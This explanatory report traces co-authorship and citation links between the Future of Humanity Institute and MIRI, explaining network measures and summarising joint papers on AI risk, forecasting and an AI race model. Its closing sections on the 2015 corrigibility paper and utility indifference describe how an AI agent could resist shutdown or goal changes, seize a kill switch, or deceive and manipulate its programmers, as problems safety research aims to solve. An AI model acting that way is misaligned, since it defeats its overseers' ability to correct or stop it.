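# Co-authorship and citation links between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

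## The two institutes and how links between literatures are measured

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, were among the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their staff wrote much of the early literature on the subject. Staff from the two institutes co-wrote some papers, cited each other's work and met at the same conferences. Researchers can use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to assess whether the institutes' writing forms one literature or two connected ones, though the answer depends a good deal on which links they count.

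### Oxford and Berkeley

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin, a benefactor of the university. The institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study humanity's long-term prospects. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central after 2009, when Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. FHI had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The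 fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's account that Sandberg acknowledges is neither unbiased nor complete.

MIRI is five years older than FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its original aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky had concluded by about 2003 that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such a system act as its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the "rationality community" of people who try to improve their own reasoning. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", a theoretical research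 programme on how an ideal agent would reason and decide, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy line of alignment work. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 work had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope for an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development. A month later, MIRI's *Communications Strategy* (2024) stated the objective as convincing the major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

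FHI and MIRI tended to publish in different places, but their habits overlapped. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg attributes this partly to limited funding, which made staff feel they had to write what other academics would recognise. Oxford University Press published several of the institute's best-known books. MIRI relied much more on technical reports and web posts. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", one of the main statements of MIRI's later outlook, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum. But MIRI researchers also wrote for conference proceedings, as Jessica Taylor did with her 2016 workshop paper on "quantilizers". FHI also produced technical reports, and its *Archived Papers* lists 26 of them, pieces "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal.

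FHI also had ties to online communities. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of his earliest hires, had both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. The forum LessWrong later grew out of it and became a home of the rationality community that MIRI was trying to build.

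### Who describes one network

Several observers describe AI safety as a single, tightly knit community. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their account, the groups were drawn together by an interest in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) and in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Their evidence comes from web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

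This ethnographic work supports a claim about culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes the findings as close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of intellectual "monoculture". People in Oxford and Berkeley could share values, vocabulary and a forum and still publish only with their own colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues could therefore be right about the community even if its co-authorship network splits into two parts.

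Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. This description doesn't fit FHI well, because it was part of a university throughout its existence, although Sandberg concedes that it neglected its relations with the faculty around it.

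In a forum discussion, *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*, one commenter disputes the charge of monoculture from experience, having taken up AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and despite knowing about MIRI, whose approach they disliked. One person's career is weak evidence, but it is notable that even this commenter names Bostrom's book and MIRI together as the usual way into the field.

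Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers and found that researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, who work on bias and other present harms, form separate communities, with most co-authorship occurring within each one. The paper describes Bostrom and Yudkowsky as joint originators of the safety tradition. Because the study sorted authors by topic and not by institute, it is not evidence for or against a split between Oxford and the Bay Area.

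### Lines between authors

In a co-authorship network, each point is an author or an institution, and a line joins two points that share a paper. Roytburg and Miller prefer such networks to citation networks because they regard signing a paper together as direct evidence of collaboration, and a citation as a noisy sign of how a reader received a work. They acknowledge that co-authorship networks don't show influence without collaboration. For example, such a network would not record Yudkowsky's talk at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Nor would it record the breakfast in December 2012, pictured in Sandberg's history, where the staff of both institutes discussed future plans.

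Two authors belong to the same component if a chain of lines of any length connects them. A cluster is a group whose members have denser ties with one another than with everyone else. Unlike component membership, clustering is a matter of degree, and one component can contain many clusters.

In a hypothetical network of six authors, A, B and C work in Oxford and have all written with one another, and D, E and F have done the same in Berkeley. Each trio forms a triangle of three lines. If C and D then write a paper together, the line between them joins all six authors into a single component. Six of the seven lines still run inside a triangle, however, so a reader looking at the drawing would see two groups.

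Modularity, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed in 2004, puts a number on that impression. For a given division of the network into groups,

Q = sum over the groups of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

where m is the number of lines in the whole network, L the number inside the group, and d the number of line-ends attached to its members. L/m is the share of all lines that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share one would expect if every author kept the same number of lines but found partners at random. With one joining line, m is 7 and each triangle has 7 of the 14 line-ends, so the score is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. With three joining lines it drops to 2 × (3/9 − 1/4), about 0.17. If all six authors went into one group, the score would be zero.

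| Lines between the triangles | Components | Lines inside a triangle | Modularity of the two-group division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 of 7 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 9 | 0.17 |
| 9 (every possible pair) | 1 | 6 of 15 | −0.10 |

FHI and MIRI can therefore be connected without forming one cluster. A single joint paper is enough to connect them, but it is little evidence about whether they form one cluster. A critic who traces a chain of shared papers from Bostrom to Yudkowsky has shown only that the two belong to the same component.

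The joining line also makes C and D brokers, since every path between the two cities runs through both of them. If C had never entered the field, A and B would have no connection to Berkeley. Roytburg and Miller test for this kind of fragility by deleting the best-connected authors and measuring again, a sensible check when a few people account for most of the joint work.

Modularity can merge small, distinct groups when the network is large, a weakness network scientists call the resolution limit. This matters here because FHI and MIRI supply only a small part of any large corpus (the set of documents under study). If the corpus grows to include papers by people who have never written with any of the six, the triangles and the line joining them stay the same, but the number of lines expected between them by chance falls. That number is 7 × 7/2m, where m is the total number of lines in the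 network. It is 3.5 when there are seven lines and just under one when there are 25. From then on, a single joining line is more than chance would give, and merging the triangles into one group produces a higher modularity score than keeping them separate. A map of the whole field may therefore put FHI and MIRI in the same group, even where an analysis of their papers alone would separate them.

A very small network can fail a significance test even when it is split as cleanly as possible. To check whether a division could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller randomly reassign the group labels on the same network many times and count how often the result is at least as divided. For the six authors, with three labels for each city, there are 20 possible assignments, and two of them reproduce the triangles. Chance would therefore produce this split one time in ten, which is above the usual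 5 per cent threshold.

The number of lines also grows with the number of authors, since a paper with n authors adds n(n − 1)/2 lines. The 2015 paper on corrigibility (the property of an AI system that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down) has three authors from MIRI and one from FHI, so it adds six lines, three of them between the institutes. A report with 26 authors adds 325. Fractional counting gives every paper the same total weight, so each line from a four-author paper counts as one sixth, and a few papers with many authors cannot determine the result. However, it gives the same share to an author who proved the theorem and one who commented on a draft.

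### Lines between documents

Citations can reveal influence between people who have never met. Bibliographic coupling measures the similarity of two documents by the number of references they share. If one paper has 20 references, another has 30, and six appear on both lists, the raw coupling is six. A common correction for length divides this by the square root of 20 × 30, which gives about 0.24. Co-citation counts the later works that cite both documents, so it can grow for decades, while coupling is fixed once both papers are published. Co-citation records how later authors group the documents, regardless of what the original authors intended.

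Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite both *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, in their sketch of where AI safety comes from. This raises the pair's co-citation count by one. The shared citation reflects how two outside researchers see the field and has no bearing on whether either book drew on the other.

If nearly everyone who writes on AI risk cites *Superintelligence*, two papers that both cite it may have little in common beyond their subject. Fractional counting corrects for this by dividing the weight of a shared reference by the number of documents that cite it, so a shared reference to an obscure workshop paper counts for more than one to a widely cited book.

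Such adjustments do not show why a work was cited. Authors cite a work because they build on it, because they think it is wrong, or out of courtesy to a colleague or a likely referee. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 FHI report, criticised the common habit in AI safety research of picturing advanced AI as an agent with its own goals. If a critique like this cites the work it opposes, the citation strengthens the measured link between them as much as an endorsement would. Distinguishing criticism from endorsement requires reading the sentence around the citation.

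Citation counts leave out ideas that influence a journal article but are not cited in it, such as those from a seminar or a forum thread. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", and his examples include the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is no guarantee of good goals.

The choice of corpus can make two literatures look more or less connected than they are. A database of journal articles would include much of FHI's output but miss most of what MIRI put on the web, and with it many of the references that might have linked the two. Roytburg and Miller's corpus covers twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. It starts in the year Oxford froze FHI's hiring and Soares gave up on MIRI's research push, so it is poorly suited to studying either institute at its height. They exclude preprints, partly because preprints lack peer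 review and partly because the same paper might be counted twice. Double counting is a fair concern for FHI's reports too. Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", for example, came out as an FHI report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017.

### Whose paper is it?

Counting ties between the institutes requires a rule for deciding which papers belong to each. The byline rule uses the affiliation printed on the paper. The support rule also accepts funding that the authors acknowledge. The career rule credits any institute where an author ever worked. For example, a doctoral student at Stanford who once worked at FHI might publish a paper acknowledging a grant from MIRI. That paper belongs to neither institute under the byline rule, to MIRI under the support rule, and to FHI under the career rule.

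The career rule covers the most papers, especially for FHI. Sandberg describes staff on contracts of two or three years, of whom maybe 30 per cent were offered extensions, along with a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. In its closing statement, FHI expected its alumni to continue working on the same questions in Oxford and around the world, so under the career rule "FHI papers" will keep appearing for decades after it closed. Every later paper by someone who has worked at both institutes, even a solo paper, also counts as a link between them. Counts made this way therefore tend towards one cluster largely because of how the rule is defined.

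Bylines, by contrast, understate the links, because they usually give an author's current employer and omit summer visits and grants. But anyone can check a byline, so this report reserves the term "joint paper" for a work whose printed byline names at least one author from each institute. Some cases are still hard to classify. The economist Robin Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and Sandberg includes Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) in his account of the institute. Whether it counts as an FHI book depends on how much weight one gives the title of research associate.

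If the two literatures form one cluster, many different pairs of authors from the two institutes should have written papers together, and the institutes should stay connected after the two or three most frequent collaborators are removed. A grouping algorithm without access to affiliations should place Oxford and Berkeley authors in the same groups. FHI and MIRI papers should share references across the institutes about as often as within each. If there are two clusters, co-authorship links between the institutes should run through a few people, the algorithm should separate authors by institute, and each institute's papers should rely on sources that the other's do not cite. The separation should also persist under a different affiliation rule and under fractional counting. A gap that appears only under the byline rule may reflect only which institute employed each author.

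Besides AI, FHI wrote about human enhancement, pandemics and extraterrestrial intelligence, which lay outside MIRI's research programme. A comparison of everything the two institutes published would therefore find two clusters because of subject matter alone, even without a social divide. A fair comparison covers only their writings on AI. Even then, citation and co-authorship may give different results, since researchers can read and cite the same works while writing only with colleagues at their own institute. Both counts could be accurate and still show one cluster by citation and two by co-authorship.

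## Joint chapters and forecasting papers, 2008 to 2018

### Yudkowsky's chapters in an Oxford book

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) is one of the earliest published ties between the two institutes. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book, and Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. If people cause their own extinction, it will probably be by mistake, so known errors of judgement are part of the risk. One is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and the worst flood they remember seems to set the limit of what they prepare for, but nobody remembers a human extinction. Another is insensitivity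 to scale. In one experiment, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Yudkowsky suspected that extinction also prompts a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that humanity may not deserve to survive.

Some of these errors lead people to underestimate danger, but the conjunction fallacy can lead them to overestimate it, because they rate a detailed story of disaster as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The experiments were about birds, floods and newspaper reports of deaths, and Yudkowsky extended their findings to extinction by inference.

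The other chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), applies a similar caution to AI. It argues that the greatest danger is that people decide too early that they understand AI. They imagine a machine mind as a kind of human mind, although human motives come from evolution and a programmer need not reproduce them. The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the builders aim at the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they aim at the right thing but their design does something else. It illustrates technical failure with a well-known, possibly apocryphal story of a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

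The chapter also explains why progress might be sudden. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly fewer than one further improvement, the process dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the process grows, like the reaction in a nuclear pile past its critical point. A small change in design could then separate a harmless system from a very powerful one, and Yudkowsky concluded that work on safety has to come first. The analogy shows that such a threshold is possible, but real AI research may not have one, since improvements could become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

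Both drafts list Yudkowsky as the sole author and the Singularity Institute as his affiliation. He sent them to several mailing lists in 2006 under the title *Two draft papers*, describing them as chapters for "Nick Bostrom's forthcoming edited volume" and asking readers to point out gross mistakes. Because Bostrom was an editor of the book and not a co-author of either chapter, a co-authorship network should not link the two men for it. Their inclusion still shows that the director of FHI thought MIRI's work belonged in a university press book.

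### Ethics for artificial minds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky co-wrote a chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). MIRI's edition lists Bostrom's affiliation as FHI and Yudkowsky's as MIRI, so the chapter is a joint paper in the strict sense.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with ordinary software. A program that takes over a social function, such as deciding on loans, should meet the standards people expect of a human official: someone must be responsible for its decisions, outsiders must be able to inspect it, and the people it affects must be able to predict it. General AI raises a harder problem. The programmers of a chess computer can't foresee its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. They can only check that it is trying to win. The safety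 of a system that acts in many fields, including ones its makers never considered, would likewise depend on knowing what the system is trying to do.

The central part of the chapter concerns moral status, which a being has if it counts morally in its own right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention two common criteria, sentience (the capacity for experiences such as pain) and sapience (capacities such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons). They then propose two principles:

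- Substrate non-discrimination: if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them, they have the same moral status.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

Both principles are conditional. Someone who believes that no computer can feel anything can accept both and still deny that any computer has moral status, because the condition about conscious experience would never be met. The dispute is then about whether silicon can support experience, which the principles leave open. The second principle extends a view that most people already hold about humans, that a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation has the same standing as any other. It also allows for special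 duties. Parents owe their own child things they don't owe a stranger's child, though both children have equal status, and the makers of an AI could have similar obligations.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose the principle that where the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length should count. A minute of pain in a mind running at a thousand times human speed would therefore count as nearly seventeen hours. They end the chapter by discussing how a superintelligence with its makers' values permanently fixed could preserve their moral mistakes, since past societies accepted practices, such as slavery, that most people now condemn.

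The two non-discrimination principles can be traced to Oxford. Bostrom's *Ethical principles in the creation of artificial minds* had already stated in 2007 that "substrate is morally irrelevant" and that a being's origin does not affect its moral status. The passages on engineering are closer to Yudkowsky's earlier work, and the chapter cites both of his contributions to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. This suggests that Bostrom and Yudkowsky divided the work, but the byline does not confirm it.

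*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), published by MIRI, collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's long argument over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson expected slower and more widely shared progress. The front matter lists Hanson's FHI title beside his post at George Mason University, so the book counts as joint work under the byline rule, even though the two men wrote most of it to argue against each other.

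### Evolution as evidence about AI

Several of the other collaborations dealt with forecasting. Some writers had argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers.

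To test the rerun version, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would need. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of these brains within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. Multiplying out the paper's figures puts the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. At the trend they cite, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, reaching even the printed lower bound of 10³¹ would take a century. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Bostrom used the estimate again in *Superintelligence*.

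Both versions also assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and the paper raises a deeper problem with this assumption. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet. Our own existence therefore seems to be little evidence about the odds, an example of what philosophers call an observation selection effect.

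How much it tells us depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. The paper illustrates the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is ten or lower.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. Before learning your number, you give heads and tails equal odds. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails, so learning that your number is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning that your number is low brings the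 odds back to even.

When applied to evolution, SIA favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that almost no other evidence matters. Even if the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who accepts SIA should still think that very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will find this objectionable, since it draws an enormous factual conclusion from almost no observation.

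Biological evidence matters more under SSA. The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. This counts against a great barrier between the first nervous systems and fairly complex brains, but it does not rule out some rare feature in the shared ancestor, or a barrier between the intelligence of crows and that of humans.

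The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence. If evolution had to pass n very improbable steps in order, the chance of finishing by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence appeared after about four fifths of Earth's habitable period, so with seven hard steps only 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely. The paper concludes that SIA strongly supports the assumption that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and that SSA offers mixed and perhaps moderate support.

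The copy of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* on Bostrom's website lists no affiliations, but a LessWrong post linking to the paper introduced Carl Shulman as a Singularity Institute research fellow and Bostrom as an FHI professor, so the paper had an author from each institute. Part of its discussion of timing draws on Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Shulman also presented the octopus and crow evidence in slides under his name alone.

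### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) lists Stuart Armstrong at FHI and Kaj Sotala at MIRI. The MIRI name must come from a later edition, since the body of the paper still has the institute's old name. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for MIRI, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

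Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but people forecasting the first human-level AI have had none. It is also easier to estimate how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. The data seemed to bear this out. Expert predictions commonly differed by fifty years, and 21 of 62 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters place AI at the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

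The comparison with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. It did have one called "expert authority", which recorded how a predictor had reached a date, and exactly 62 entries carried that label. The authors had apparently read it as a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictors again by their actual field:

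| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, although the samples are very small. But Armstrong still saw the preference for dates a couple of decades away in every group except "others".

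AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Katja Grace led and MIRI hosted at the time, rebuilt the dataset. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and adds some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median of Armstrong's dates was still 2030. AI Impacts then recorded the first year in which each predictor had implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median of those years was 2037. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for general-AI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Age and predicted waiting time had almost no correlation, which supports the original finding about lifespans.

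Armstrong and Sotala also inferred that current forecasts were probably flawed because they resembled the 15 that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection effect in this comparison. Suppose forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 each predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Failed predictions would be shorter than average even though forecasting habits had not changed. If failed and current predictions have the same distribution of lengths, habits must have changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. However, a direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 does show similar waiting times, which still supports some of their pessimism.

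Armstrong and Sotala worked together again, with ÓhÉigeartaigh, on *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which applied the same tools to five well-known cases, among them Kurzweil's forecasts and the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The dataset, the paper based on it and the later correction are stronger evidence of a working connection than a single shared byline, because people tied to both institutes used the same material and checked one another's results.

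### A model of an AI race

Forecasts of AI raised the question of how competing developers would behave as they got closer to building it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this as a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

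A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own success is worth 1. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone.

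When no team knows any capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is (ε/µ) × s × e. The expected loss is the extra risk ε multiplied by the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, that formula gives complete safety and so no risk of disaster. The paper's equations give a risk of one third if each team learns only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Halving the enmity reduces those risks of one third and 42 per cent to about 19 and 23 per cent.

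The result on information has exceptions. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. The safest case also requires teams to be ignorant of their own abilities. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the state of AI research at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but it is less plausible for developers who can measure their own systems. The paper also notes that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement to slow down, and its model does not include negotiation between teams. The advice to reduce enmity is more robust, since less enmity lowered the risk in every version of the model.

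FHI issued *Racing to the precipice* as a technical report and printed no separate affiliations for its three authors. MIRI announced that Shulman had contributed to it while he was a MIRI research fellow. The paper therefore links the institutes in substance, but would not count under a strict reading of the byline rule. *AI & Society* published it online in 2015 and in print in 2016. Two of the report's seven references are to work by FHI staff and two are to work by MIRI staff, including Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. The paper also makes the network less dependent on Bostrom, because Armstrong would still connect FHI to both Shulman and Sotala if Bostrom were removed.

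### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and four co-authors then surveyed researchers for "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", which they posted in 2017 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. A repeat of the survey in 2023 gave an earlier date, 2047, for the same probability.

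Wording made a large difference. When the team asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the median estimate rose to 122 years, although the two outcomes are nearly the same. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task decades sooner than those from North America did. The survey avoided a weakness of the 2012 dataset, which contained only predictions that people had chosen to make in public, but its respondents were not necessarily good forecasters.

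The 2017 survey's byline names AI Impacts, FHI and Yale University, but not MIRI. MIRI hosted AI Impacts, so the survey links FHI and MIRI only if AI Impacts counts as part of MIRI.

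## The 2015 corrigibility paper

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky under MIRI and Stuart Armstrong under FHI. Later writers on how to keep AI systems correctable still start from its definitions.

### How the paper came about

MIRI supported the research and released the paper on 18 October 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, described corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI" research, MIRI's name at the time for work on making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Soares presented the paper in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, during the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). FHI also listed *Corrigibility* among its own publications, but with Armstrong as third author instead of fourth.

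The concept came from discussions at MIRI, but the name came later, from outside both institutes. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook what to call the idea, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning", using the dictionary sense of corrigible, capable of being corrected. Yudkowsky later remembered coining the word himself, but credited Miles after someone found the thread.

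The paper starts from an argument that writers at both institutes had already made. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing the goal, since a version of itself with a different goal would neglect the present one. Soares and colleagues cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky for this, along with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. This resistance matters because programmers probably can't specify the right goal at the first attempt.

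At a minimum, a corrigible agent in the paper's sense tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, and it stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues reject two easy ways of getting such an agent. Programmers could penalise deception, but the agent would still gain from misleading them and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Programmers could also leave the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, but doesn't yet know whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, would willingly learn the answer. It would still resist anyone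 who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, and the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

### Utility indifference

The paper's main technical device came from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), a five-page technical report from FHI in Oxford. Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A very intelligent AI would plan to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed making the AI value its own destruction exactly as highly as its survival, so that it would have no reason to interfere with the detonator.

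The method needs a chance event between the detonator and the explosives, such as a quantum measurement that nearly always lets the signal through. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Let E₁ be the worlds in which the signal gets through and E₀ those in which it fails, and let U be the average utility within a group. In the worlds where the signal gets through, Armstrong replaces the AI's utility u with

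v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and he leaves it unchanged in the others. If the AI expects 10 units of utility when the signal fails and none when it gets through, the formula adds 10 to every world in which it gets through. The AI then expects 10 either way, and gains nothing by disarming the explosives. The programmers need access to the utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) explains why he did not simply make the AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. "The button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very intelligent system. An indifferent AI keeps its true beliefs but acts as if the button's signal will fail. It also has no reason to protect the button, and might dismantle it for raw materials.

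The same AAAI workshop accepted this second paper, which extends indifference from shutdown to changes of goal. It illustrates the need for this with an agent that is unsure whether to value cake or death. The agent gives the two values even odds, can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can ask its programmers which value is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths. By its current, evenly split values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it instead used the values it would hold after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 2.

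Armstrong shows that subtler forms of the problem remain after this correction, and turns to indifference. When the programmers switch an agent from goal u to goal v, a constant compensates it for what it expected to achieve under u. The agent pursues u fully before the change and v fully after, and has no reason to hasten or resist the change.

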